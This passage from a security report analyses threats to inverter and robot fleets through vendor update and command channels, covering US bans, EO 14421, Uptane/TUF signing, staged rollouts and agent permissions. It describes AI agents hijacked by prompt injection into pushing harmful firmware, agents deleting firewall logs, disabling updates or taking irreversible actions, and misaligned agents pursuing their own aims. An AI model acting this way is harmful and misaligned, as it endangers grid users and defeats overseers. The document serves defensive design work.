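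The agencies mainly consider AI systems that make mistakes and outsiders who manipulate a system's data, its model or, through prompt injection, its instructions, which includes hijacking an agent. The guide does not discuss an agent that pursues its own aim, though some of the same measures would restrict one. The guide is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, who have engineers and change procedures. A household whose inverter vendor uses an agent to run its cloud platform has neither, and may not know the agent exists.

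### Threat models for autonomous agents

A threat model describes who might attack, what access and abilities they might have, and what needs protection. The documents above support some changes to threat models for autonomous agents, but other changes are inferences.

| Change to the threat model | What the documents state | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can be software | IEC 62443 makes software identify itself from SL 2; CISA wants separate AI identities in logs | An agent's account needs limits at least as strict as those for an employee whom the company does not fully trust |
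| Many small sites can act together | FERC and NERC say so for low-impact sites | Fleet platforms need protection that matches the total capacity they can reach |
| Safety functions must survive a hostile controller | The Machinery Regulation covers attacks by third parties; CISA wants failsafes for AI | They must also survive the owner's own agent and a signed update from the vendor |

NERC's roadmap describes insiders as people who intend harm, ignore the rules or make mistakes. Its separate entry on AI treats the AI as the target of an attack, with a scenario in which poisoned training data makes a voltage control system unstable. An AI agent that misuses its own access would belong under both the insider and AI headings.

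Rules for human insiders do not transfer easily to AI agents. For medium- and high-impact systems, NERC requires an identity check and a seven-year criminal history check before a person gets access. An agent has no such history, and its good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of what it will do after reading a malicious message. Interactive remote access triggers NERC's multi-factor authentication requirement, but NERC's glossary has defined it as access that a person initiates, excluding routine communication between systems. An agent that decides for itself to log in does not fit clearly into either category.

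Human approval, the safeguard that CISA relies on most, can stop a hijacked or misaligned agent if the approver understands the action, but not a misused agent, whose operator would approve the harmful action. The CIP standards, Regulation 155 and the Cyber Resilience Act have the same weakness because they give security duties to operators or manufacturers and depend on their good faith. Governments use restrictions by country of production to try to deal with manufacturers they do not trust.

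An assessor using the IEC method can also miss the combined effect of many sites. An assessor who examines one solar farm at a time may reasonably choose a low target for each, because losing any one would do little harm. But if a single platform can command 200 of the farms, the link to that platform needs a target that reflects all 200. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues come close to this conclusion, but the CIP standards do not yet require such a target for DERs. Agents worsen the problem by making it easier to attack many separate sites.

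Hostile controllers are already a practical concern. Folkerth quotes a US government warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers who loaded an altered program onto a controller at an American organisation. The program kept the controller's normal functions but overrode instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. The change would not have affected a safety device that the main controller cannot reprogram, such as a mechanical relief valve.

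The Machinery Regulation's term "third parties" plainly includes an outsider who hijacks an agent. It is harder to apply to an owner who misuses one, or to a misaligned agent, which may involve no malicious person at all. A manufacturer that wanted to cover all these cases would design the safety function to stay effective regardless of who or what sends the command.

A home inverter's firmware controls both its safety functions and its power output, so a single harmful update could alter both. Fuses would still protect each house's wiring, because no software controls them, but they would not stabilize the grid.

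## Do bans on foreign-made devices address the risk?

Bans on foreign-made devices can reduce the chance that a foreign government will use a manufacturer's remote access against another country's grid. Two US measures from the summer of 2026 aim partly to do this, but so far they leave devices already in use connected. Neither would stop a hijacked AI agent working inside an American manufacturer's update channel.

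### The FCC's Covered List

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced inverters and mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and listed equipment can't get it. National security agencies make the security judgement, and the law requires the FCC to list equipment when they determine that the risk is unacceptable. A group convened by the White House had sent the FCC two such determinations on 27 July.

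The FCC notice (2026) quotes both. The one on inverters says that weaknesses in their remote connections could "enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". The one on robots warns that hostile actors could use them to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

The listing applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), retailers can still import and sell models that were already authorised, owners can keep using devices they have bought, and the listing does not restrict what federal agencies buy. It also does not stop anyone from running an installed inverter or connecting it to the grid, as the law firm Stoel Rives notes in *It Happened* (2026).

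Whether a device counts as foreign depends on where it is built and where its parts come from, not on who owns the company that makes it. Under the original definition, a domestic inverter must be made in a US factory, and American parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. An inverter that an American brand builds abroad is therefore foreign, while one that a Chinese-owned company builds in the United States may be domestic. The definition does not cover who writes the firmware or who can log in to the device.

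The robot category includes humanoids and quadrupeds. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, it may also include automated vehicles that carry goods around warehouses, even those that follow fixed paths.

Manufacturers were unsure which existing inverters they could still sell. The FCC had not explicitly regulated inverters before, and its records mostly showed authorisations for the radio parts inside them. Bonner (2026) reported in *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters* that either no complete inverter had prior authorisation, so the FCC had blocked all imports, or an inverter with an authorised radio part could still enter. Stoel Rives notes that manufacturers can authorise some equipment through their own declarations, which do not appear in the public database, so the records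 alone may not settle the question.

### Conditional approvals

A foreign manufacturer can apply for an exemption, called a conditional approval, until 1 January 2028. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, decides applications for robots. Either that department or the Department of Homeland Security can decide applications for inverters.

According to Stoel Rives, applicants must disclose their owners and any foreign government influence. They must also list the origin of every component, say where their software and firmware come from, and identify who owns the software updates. They must submit a plan to start or expand manufacturing in the United States, with spending commitments and quarterly progress reports. The guidance includes no code audit, and a company cannot qualify by proving that outsiders can't manipulate its device.

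The SunSpec Alliance, which promotes its own security certification, describes the process differently, writing that manufacturers now have to show how they have dealt with the main security risks in their devices, code and suppliers (SunSpec, 2026). Stoel Rives's account is more convincing because it goes through the application requirements in detail and the firm has no certificate to promote. A buyer would learn from an approval where a company plans to build inverters, but little about whether an intruder could take them over.

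Zyxel and EnGenius have obtained such approvals for home routers under a similar listing, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*. No inverter is known to have received one.

### The August revision

On 20 August, after a further determination from the Department of War, the FCC narrowed the inverter category to inverters designed to work alongside the utility grid. An inverter that powers an off-grid cabin is exempt because misuse would have only local effects.

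The FCC also stopped treating inverters as foreign if they qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic production. This could help American factories whose inverters fail the 65% test because they contain too many imported parts. The credit excludes products made with material assistance from certain prohibited foreign entities, so the manufacturer's foreign ties do matter for these inverters.

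The revision made the rule stricter in another respect. Bonner's sources had suggested importing "dumb" inverters without any wireless connection and adding an authorised communication device afterwards. The new definition includes any grid inverter designed to accept such a device, which appears to rule out that approach. This makes sense for security, because a plug-in modem can give a manufacturer the same access as a built-in one.

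### Updates for devices already in use

The listing nearly cut off security updates to foreign inverters and robots already in the United States. Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, manufacturers of listed equipment lose the usual permission to change a device, including its firmware, after the FCC has authorised it.

The FCC suspended that rule for these devices on the day of the listing. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. The permitted updates include security patches and updates that keep a device compatible with other systems. Hardware changes remain prohibited, and Stoel Rives expects this to cause difficulty as parts become obsolete during a solar plant's life.

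The FCC's waiver keeps open the update channel that a hostile manufacturer would use. This is reasonable, because without the waiver known flaws would stay open to any attacker, but it relies on the manufacturer's good behaviour. Minor changes generally do not require a filing, so the FCC would not normally see an update before it reached people's homes. A manufacturer that sent harmful firmware would break the terms of the waiver, but the waiver includes no technical check to stop it.

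Existing devices will also remain in use for a long time. Suppose the imaginary vendor with 200,000 inverters is foreign and stops selling in the United States, and owners replace its inverters evenly over 15 years. After five years, about 133,000 would remain, totaling roughly 667 megawatts of capacity. If the waiver had expired by then, the manufacturer could no longer lawfully update them, even with security patches.

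### Executive Order 14421

President Donald Trump signed a broader measure, Executive Order 14421, on 26 August 2026. It declares a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system (the high-voltage grid and the power stations that keep it reliable). Some early commentary, including *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026), incorrectly numbers the order 14420.

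*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) lists inverters, batteries, transformers and industrial controllers among the equipment it affects. It prohibits buying, importing or installing foreign-produced equipment once the Secretary of Energy determines that the transaction involves a covered foreign entity and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Covered entities include countries under a US arms embargo and companies that their governments control. In *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, Bonner (2026) counts 24 such countries, of which China matters most here. The Secretary can add others.

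The order can apply even if the hardware has no foreign connection, because a covered company might supply the firmware, a digital service, maintenance or remote access. For example, an inverter built in an allied country could be covered if a Chinese company can log in to it. Agencies may also consider how equipment receives updates when deciding what is in scope. The order therefore addresses the update and command channels much more directly than the FCC's test, which looks at what the parts cost.

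The order may leave a gap because it defines "foreign-produced" as not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. Read literally, the ban on new purchases would not cover an inverter assembled in Texas, even if a Chinese company wrote its firmware. The Department of Energy may settle whether such devices are covered in its implementing rules.

The order also lets the Secretary set conditions for using, servicing or updating foreign equipment that was already installed, and require owners to monitor, isolate, disconnect or remove it. Before ordering isolation, disconnection, replacement or removal, the Secretary must consider reliability, safety and the availability of secure replacements. At a large solar plant, the department could therefore restrict firmware updates that the FCC's waiver permits.

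The order does not cover household inverters because it excludes local distribution, the low-voltage part of the grid that serves homes and most businesses.

| Equipment | FCC listing | Executive Order 14421 |
|---|---|---|
| New household inverter | Bars new foreign-produced models | Does not apply |
| Installed household inverter | Use continues; updates allowed until at least 2029 | Does not apply |
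| New inverter for a large plant | Bars new foreign-produced models | Purchase prohibited if the Secretary finds an undue risk |
| Installed inverter at a large plant | Use continues; updates allowed until at least 2029 | Secretary can impose conditions, including removal |
| New mobile robot | Bars new foreign-produced models | Does not apply |

### The missing implementing rules

The order gave the Department of Energy 120 days to publish implementing rules. They are due around 24 December 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The department had not published them by early November, when Bonner reported that the order was not yet blocking any transactions.

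The Department of Energy asked the industry for advice in September. In its blog post *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), it promised a predictable path for both existing equipment and future purchases. According to *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the department asked what records owners of installed equipment keep on firmware versions and remote access. It also asked which measures short of removal might work, such as replacing the firmware or separating the equipment from other networks. Comments closed on 9 October.

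The rules may be narrow or late. Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, but it was unclear about what it prohibited and the government never fully implemented it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*.

### Lithuania and the European Union

Lithuania restricts remote access to devices instead of banning the devices themselves. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law blocking remote Chinese access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Reuters reported in 2025 that the law in effect restricts the use of Chinese inverters, and quoted the energy minister as saying that Lithuania could extend it to smaller rooftop systems.

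Limiting access works whatever the reason for the misuse. If a plant has actually cut the manufacturer's connection, a command from the manufacturer's servers can't reach it, whether it came from a government or a hijacked AI agent. But the plant still needs firmware updates, and one from the manufacturer can contain harmful code even if the owner installs it locally.

The threshold also leaves out households, so the law would not apply to any of the imaginary vendor's 200,000 inverters.

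In 2026 the European Union limited its funding for projects that use equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk. This affects developers who want public support, but households can still buy Chinese inverters with their own money. Most of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs, and much of that was probably built without EU funds.

### The case for judging devices by origin

Security testing can't show whether a manufacturer will later act against its customers. Experts cited by Reuters in 2025 pointed out that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, which could give the government control over Chinese-made inverters on foreign grids. A manufacturer with honest engineers, careful code signing and a clean inspection record could still be forced to issue a harmful update, and that update would carry a valid signature.

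Product-security laws offer little help when a hostile government can compel the manufacturer, because they mostly rely on the manufacturer to protect its own update channel. Buying from a manufacturer that such a government can't compel removes this risk. This argument for bans doesn't depend on proof of hidden radios, since manufacturers have remote access by design.

Political intentions can change much faster than equipment. In 2025 Danish military intelligence thought it unlikely that China currently intended destructive cyberattacks on Denmark, but inverters installed that year could still be running in 2040. A government that waits for evidence of hostile intent may be unable to replace the equipment in time.

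Derentz, of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls the executive order's assessment of these vulnerabilities "directionally right" and hopes it will lead to shared markets for trusted suppliers from allied countries. His colleague Willey wants the Department of Energy to focus on battery management systems, the electronics that supervise large batteries, because some can be accessed and manipulated remotely. He says batteries imported from allied countries often contain Chinese components. South Korea and Japan each supplied more grid batteries to the United States than China did in the first half of 2026, so a rule based only on the country of final assembly would miss many Chinese parts.

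### Objections to origin rules

The argument that a government could compel manufacturers to cooperate supports restrictions on China much better than a ban on every foreign country. The FCC treats a new inverter model built in Germany, a US ally, like one built in China unless the German model gets an exemption. The determination behind the listing also cites the lack of a secure American supply chain, which helps explain the wider ban. That concern is legitimate, but more American factories would not necessarily make inverters harder to hack.

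In *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026), industry critics say that restrictions based on geography "miss the point" and threaten investment, and they want rules based on what equipment can do. Anonymous sources in the energy storage industry raised similar objections with Bonner, and one said that many public comments favoured keeping NERC's existing security standards. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump’s bulk power executive order* notes that most of the items listed in the order are hardware, while the feared attacks would come through software.

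This criticism fits the FCC listing better than the executive order, which requires a finding of risk before it blocks a purchase. The industry's preferred alternative, NERC's security standards, is also incomplete. The standards don't apply to household inverters or to the platforms that control them, so the largest groups of small devices would be left unprotected.

Critics can also cite the Department of Energy's inspection, which found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions in the inverters it examined. This weakens any claim that Chinese manufacturers have been caught planting such functions, but not the concern that a manufacturer could start misusing declared remote access at any time.

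China rejects the security argument. In 2025 its embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed stretching the concept of national security this way. This general denial gave foreign buyers no way to verify whether a manufacturer could refuse a government order.

Estimates of the cost vary because nobody yet knows how much equipment the executive order will affect. Industry forecasts cited by Bonner suggest that American factories will meet only about 40% of US demand for solar and battery inverters in 2027. Existing foreign models can fill part of the gap if the FCC accepts that they have prior authorisation. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* say the order could make projects more expensive and slower to build.

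Transformers would be especially hard to replace. Bazilian, the third Atlantic Council author, writes that imports have historically supplied about 80% of large transformers in the United States, and that some buyers waited as long as 210 weeks in 2024. A wide ban could therefore make the grid less reliable. A narrower ban might cost customers little. A commentator quoted by Deseret News (2026) expects no effect on electricity rates if the government limits the order to the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries. Rocky Mountain Power, a utility that serves Utah, began removing risky foreign equipment years ago and also does not seem to expect higher rates.

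### A compromised agent in a domestic company

These rules help most when the compromised agent works for a foreign manufacturer. If a government ordered the manufacturer to turn its AI agent against customers abroad, the agent would be able to reach fewer devices after years of restrictions on new device models. At large US plants, the Department of Energy could go further by cutting off the manufacturer's access or removing its equipment. Both steps would work just as well if an outsider had hijacked the agent or if the agent were pursuing its own aim.

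Suppose the imaginary vendor is American and builds its inverters in Ohio, with enough domestic parts to satisfy the FCC. It lets an AI agent release firmware. The agent follows instructions hidden in a malicious message and sends harmful firmware to all 200,000 inverters, which install it because its signature is valid. The vendor has complied with every origin rule, but its customers are no safer than if it had been foreign.

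Large failures have already come through American companies, which a US rule based on origin would allow. Attackers used Viasat's management system to disable satellite modems in 2022, and CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in 2024. The attackers in Poland did not need any manufacturer's channel.

Origin rules could make a domestic update channel a more valuable target. If foreign brands leave a market and only a few domestic manufacturers replace them, more homes will depend on each remaining channel. In 2015, one American company, Enphase, could already reach more than half of Oahu's distributed solar capacity. New domestic manufacturers could offset this concentration by dividing the market.

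Device bans also don't address control through fleet platforms. An American company can run a virtual power plant made up of inverters from many countries, and an agent logged in to the company's platform can command all of them. The FCC listing restricts which new models can join that fleet but doesn't limit what the company's own accounts can do.

Executive Order 14421 comes closer than the other US measure to addressing a compromised AI agent, because it lets the Secretary of Energy require owners to isolate and monitor equipment. Those precautions could limit the effects of a harmful command regardless of who sent it. But they can be required under the order only for foreign-manufactured or foreign-operated equipment, so the Secretary cannot use it to require them at a plant that an American company built and runs with American inverters.

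## Which safeguards limit the damage from a compromised update channel?

A vendor can make a harmful update much less likely by requiring several people to approve each release, with keys that no person, server or AI agent can use alone. If a harmful update gets out anyway, staged releases and limits built into the devices can stop it from disabling a whole fleet. These protections work whether the vendor is domestic or foreign, but they slow security patches and make remote support harder.

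### The Update Framework

In the simplest form of code signing, anyone who obtains one key can approve anything. The Update Framework (TUF), an open-source design first published in 2010, assumes that attackers will sometimes steal keys and limits what each key can do. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four signing roles:

- The root role lists the keys that devices should trust for each role, and how many signatures each role needs.
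- The targets role approves the update files, identifying each by its size and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It can delegate some files to others, such as a supplier.
- The snapshot role records which versions of these approvals belong together, so an attacker cannot mix old and new files.
- The timestamp role confirms at frequent intervals which snapshot is the latest, so a device can tell if somebody is hiding new updates from it.

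Software signs with the timestamp key so often that it usually has to be on an internet-connected server. An attacker who stole only that key could hide new updates but could not approve a file. The root and targets keys sign less often, so a vendor can keep them offline, for example on a hardware token in a safe. The Update Framework's *Security* adds that trust should expire unless somebody renews it, and that a vendor should be able to replace a stolen key quickly.

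Some connected devices already use TUF. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the device-software company Foundries.io, explains how customers can require two signatures for updates to production devices and only one for test devices.

### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which can contain more than 100 small computers from different suppliers. Its main addition is a second server. The Image repository holds the software, and people approve its files with offline keys, perhaps once or twice a month. The Director repository uses online keys and automatically selects which of those files each car should install. The car's main computer accepts a file only if the information from both servers matches.

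An attacker who controls only the Director can therefore choose among approved files but cannot add a new one. A release counter, which the manufacturer signs with offline keys, also stops the attacker from choosing an old version with known flaws. Because of this rollback protection, staff have to bring out the offline keys before they can return cars to an earlier version. Some of the smaller computers in a car have weaker protection because they can't perform all the checks and rely on the Director alone.

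Uptane assumes that no attacker controls both servers. Its standard also doesn't cover malicious code in a file that trusted people have approved, or attacks on the systems that compile the software. A compromised coding agent would probably do its damage in one of those two ways. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a companion tool called in-toto checks that an authorised party carried out each step of production. A compromised agent's work will still pass this check if the agent is an authorised party.

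Vendors often keep signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) warns that a compromise at this level could still allow someone to distribute malicious firmware with valid signatures on a large scale. The module prevents theft of the key but signs whatever an authorised account submits, so a compromised agent with such an account could get malicious firmware signed without stealing the key.

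### How well Uptane works

In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) used automated mathematical checks to look for flaws in Uptane's design. They found six new flaws and confirmed five known ones. Some of these flaws could let an attacker block updates or make a vehicle install the wrong ones. They also proved that, within their model, no attack was possible for 14 combinations of attacker and security goal. The organisation behind the standard acknowledged the flaws and suggested changes to its documents.

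Manufacturers can also weaken the design when they implement it. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2023 study that tested sample Uptane software on real hardware. The defences worked against the attacks tested, but some attacks succeeded when the software left out protections such as checking expiry dates.

It is hard to tell how many vehicles have these protections. Hagen and colleagues call Uptane widely adopted, while Lorch and colleagues wrote a year earlier that it was not yet in wide use. The Uptane project says several major carmakers have adopted it but gives no count of vehicles and names few companies. One of the users it lists has removed the Uptane checks from its version and kept only the simpler TUF checks. Another, Torizon, offers Uptane for industrial devices.

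### Approval by two of three keys

Suppose that three employees of the imaginary inverter vendor each hold a signing key, and that its inverters accept firmware signed with any two. Each key has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. An attacker who obtains exactly two keys, or all three, can sign harmful firmware:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.725%

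That is about a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key. But requiring several signatures could delay an urgent patch. If each employee has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the patch is ready, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the vendor can't sign an urgent patch |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three keys | 0.725% | 2.8% |
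| Three of three keys | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

Requiring any two of three employees to sign each update with their own keys is more secure than relying on a single key, because an attacker who steals one key can't release an update. It is also more reliable, because the other two employees can sign when one is away. However, every release takes a second person's time.

Now suppose the vendor lets an AI agent use all three keys to speed up its releases, and the agent also has a 5% chance of being compromised. A compromised agent can supply every signature. Adding the chance that an attacker obtains two keys some other way gives a total risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725, or about 5.7%, which is slightly worse than having one key. The risk is the same if the agent can use only two of the keys, because two are enough, but it falls to about 1.2% if the agent can use only one.

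Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring five of eight administrators to sign for the root role and three of four keys for the targets role on the Image repository. It describes one key as enough for the Director's online roles, since an attacker who took over the server could use every key stored there.

The keys can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. One administrator might be able to reset all three employees' accounts. Three employees might approve a release after reading the same agent's summary of it. Three agents built on the same model might all obey the same malicious message.

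### Checking what people signed

Approvers can miss harmful code, so it helps if outsiders can check releases too. One way to support this is a public release log that the vendor can add to but cannot secretly change. The vendor enters the hash of each release, and devices refuse any file whose hash isn't in the log. This makes it hard to send a harmful release secretly to a single region or customer, though it doesn't prevent harmful releases altogether.

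A log is useful only if somebody checks it. Web browsers rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites, and Google used them in 2015 to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for Google's domain without permission. Google also keeps a public log of system software for its Pixel phones. An inverter vendor would have to pay to run and monitor a log, and each new entry would alert attackers that a patch exists.

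Reproducible builds can expose tampering during compilation. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical file. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software while the company was compiling it. SolarWinds signed the result, and thousands of customers installed it. An independent build from the clean source code would have produced a different file.

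More than 90% of the software packages in Debian, a widely used free operating system, already build reproducibly. For an inverter vendor, the main obstacle may be secrecy, since somebody outside the company would need its source code to check its builds. Reproducible builds also can't reveal malicious code already in the source, where a coding agent could put it.

Independent firmware analysis can find such code, and pv magazine reports that the US Department of Energy recommends it. The analysis is more useful with logs, which analysts can use to check whether customers received the same file they examined, and with reproducible builds, which let them work from source code and concentrate on what has changed. Uptane lets manufacturers encrypt their software to protect trade secrets, but this makes outside analysis harder.

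### Releasing updates in stages

Uptane's guide recommends trying new software on a set of reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. Staged releases like this limit how many vehicles receive a bad update, but they also delay useful updates.

Suppose the imaginary vendor waits two days after updating its first 2,000 inverters, and five more after the next 18,000. The remaining 180,000 would get the update after a week. The average wait for each security patch would be about six and a half days. The vendor could shorten the pauses for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and require an extra approval to do so.

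The first group of devices to receive an update should be spread across many areas. If all 2,000 inverters were in one valley, a bad update could disturb the local voltage even though their combined 10 megawatts is trivial for the whole grid.

A pause between rollout stages may not expose malicious code that stays inactive at first, as the SolarWinds code did after installation. Staging therefore works better if outside analysts examine the firmware during the pause. To prevent whoever controls the release server from skipping the pauses, each device could refuse an update until it has been in the public log for a set time, with exceptions only for patches that carry extra signatures.

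### Limits that an update cannot change

Besides fuses and mechanical switches, a device can have a separate protective circuit with no network connection, which malicious firmware can't alter. Such a circuit could disconnect an inverter when the voltage is unsafe, and a separate safety controller could cap a robot arm's speed.

Medical accidents in the 1980s showed the value of hardware limits. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for safety checks that earlier models had also performed in hardware. Software errors caused massive overdoses in at least six patients. The older Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but its hardware protections prevented overdoses.

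Fixed limits are hard to change when the rules change. If the settings that Enphase updated remotely on Oahu had been fixed in hardware, technicians would have had to visit the roofs. A sensible compromise might be to fix only the outer limits and leave finer settings adjustable. Hardware limits also can't force an inverter to keep producing power, so they offer little protection against an update that switches it off.

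Devices should also be able to work without the vendor's server, just as the Polish wind and solar farms kept running without remote control. If an inverter needs permission from a server to run, anyone who controls the server can stop it. In their guide to AI in industrial systems, CISA and its partner agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

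Local operation has few drawbacks if the device normally stays connected and can keep working when the connection fails. Owners give up much more if they disconnect it permanently, because they lose remote diagnosis, automatic patches and any income from joining a virtual power plant.

### Restricting commands and stopping a fleet

Code signing doesn't protect the command channel, so a vendor also has to limit what remote accounts can do. For example, a vendor could let an installer read data from every customer's inverter but change settings on only one at a time. SEIA (2026) notes that remote access helps companies monitor equipment, automate maintenance and manage patches. Tighter restrictions would require more site visits and slow repairs.

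Devices can also delay commands. Suppose each of the imaginary vendor's inverters waits a random time, up to an hour, before obeying an order to switch off. If the fleet was running at full power, a false order would remove about 17 megawatts a minute instead of 1,000 megawatts at once. Reserves could respond more easily, and staff would have time to cancel the order. But a virtual power plant that sells fast backup power can't wait an hour, so the vendor would need to exempt it and cap how much power it could switch. Harmful firmware could remove the delay unless a separate chip enforced it.

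For a fleet of inverters, an emergency stop should halt updates and commands while the inverters keep running on their last safe settings. Switching them all off would cause the loss of power that an attacker may want. One person should be able to trigger the stop, but resuming updates and commands should require several. The stop has to use different accounts and servers from the release system, or an intruder could disable both. This separate system is another one for the vendor to protect, and an attacker who controlled it could block an urgent patch.

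Robots need a physical stop as well, because a person standing next to one can't wait for the vendor.

### Recovering by hand

After a serious key compromise, Uptane's guide recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, for example at dealerships. Without special security hardware, a manufacturer can't easily be sure that a remote update has repaired a compromised computer. Uptane also supports updates from a USB drive or a mechanic's diagnostic tool, and the vehicle checks the signatures on these updates too.

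Owners can't drive an inverter to a dealership, so technicians would have to visit each home. If the imaginary vendor had 500 technicians who each visited four homes a day, repairing all 200,000 inverters would take 100 days. Letting owners install the repair from a USB stick would be faster, but some would need help, and criminals could send out fake sticks. An inverter would reject a fake only if it still checked signatures correctly, and malicious firmware may have stopped it from doing so. A small recovery program that ordinary updates can't overwrite would help, though a flaw in that program would be hard to fix.

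Working backups helped the second Polish heat and power plant recover quickly. A vendor has to practise recovery to know whether it works, but practice takes staff time, spare equipment and occasional shutdowns, and an inverter vendor would have to repeat it for every model it supports.

### Permissions for AI agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. A vendor that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent release firmware to a fleet.

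In one of the guide's examples, an agent installs security patches on a company's devices and has permission to change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence that investigators might need. Narrower permissions would have let it install the patch but not change the logs. The guide also warns that an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

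The imaginary vendor could apply this advice by dividing the work between agents and people.

| Work | What an agent could do alone | What would need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing firmware | Propose changes and run tests | Accepting a change |
| Signing | Nothing | Every signature, from two people |
| Releasing | Monitor the first group and pause the release | Starting each stage or shortening a pause |
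| Running the fleet | Read data and adjust one device within set limits | Any command to many devices |

The agent can pause a release on its own because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken release. A compromised agent could still use pauses to hold back a patch, so every pause should trigger an alert to staff.

Agents also need credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens, to use other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal these credentials when companies leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The news site CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend short-lived credentials and a separate, verified identity for each agent. A token that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in an old file. Short-lived tokens don't help if the agent itself is compromised,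 because it will keep receiving new ones. The system should therefore check permissions at every action and let staff cut the agent off immediately. Another drawback of short-lived tokens is that work stops whenever the service issuing them fails.

CyberScoop also reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. One useful test for designers is whether an action can be undone. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026, an AI assistant trying to book gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. A command that disables an inverter's network connection would be similarly hard to undo.

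Staff may stop reading approval requests if an agent sends 200 a day, so a vendor should reserve human approval for actions that affect many devices or can't be reversed. The approver also needs information from a source other than the agent, such as a list of code changes from the build system and the number of devices affected. The agencies acknowledge that security practice has not fully caught up with AI agents, so companies that adopt these measures will have to test how well they work.
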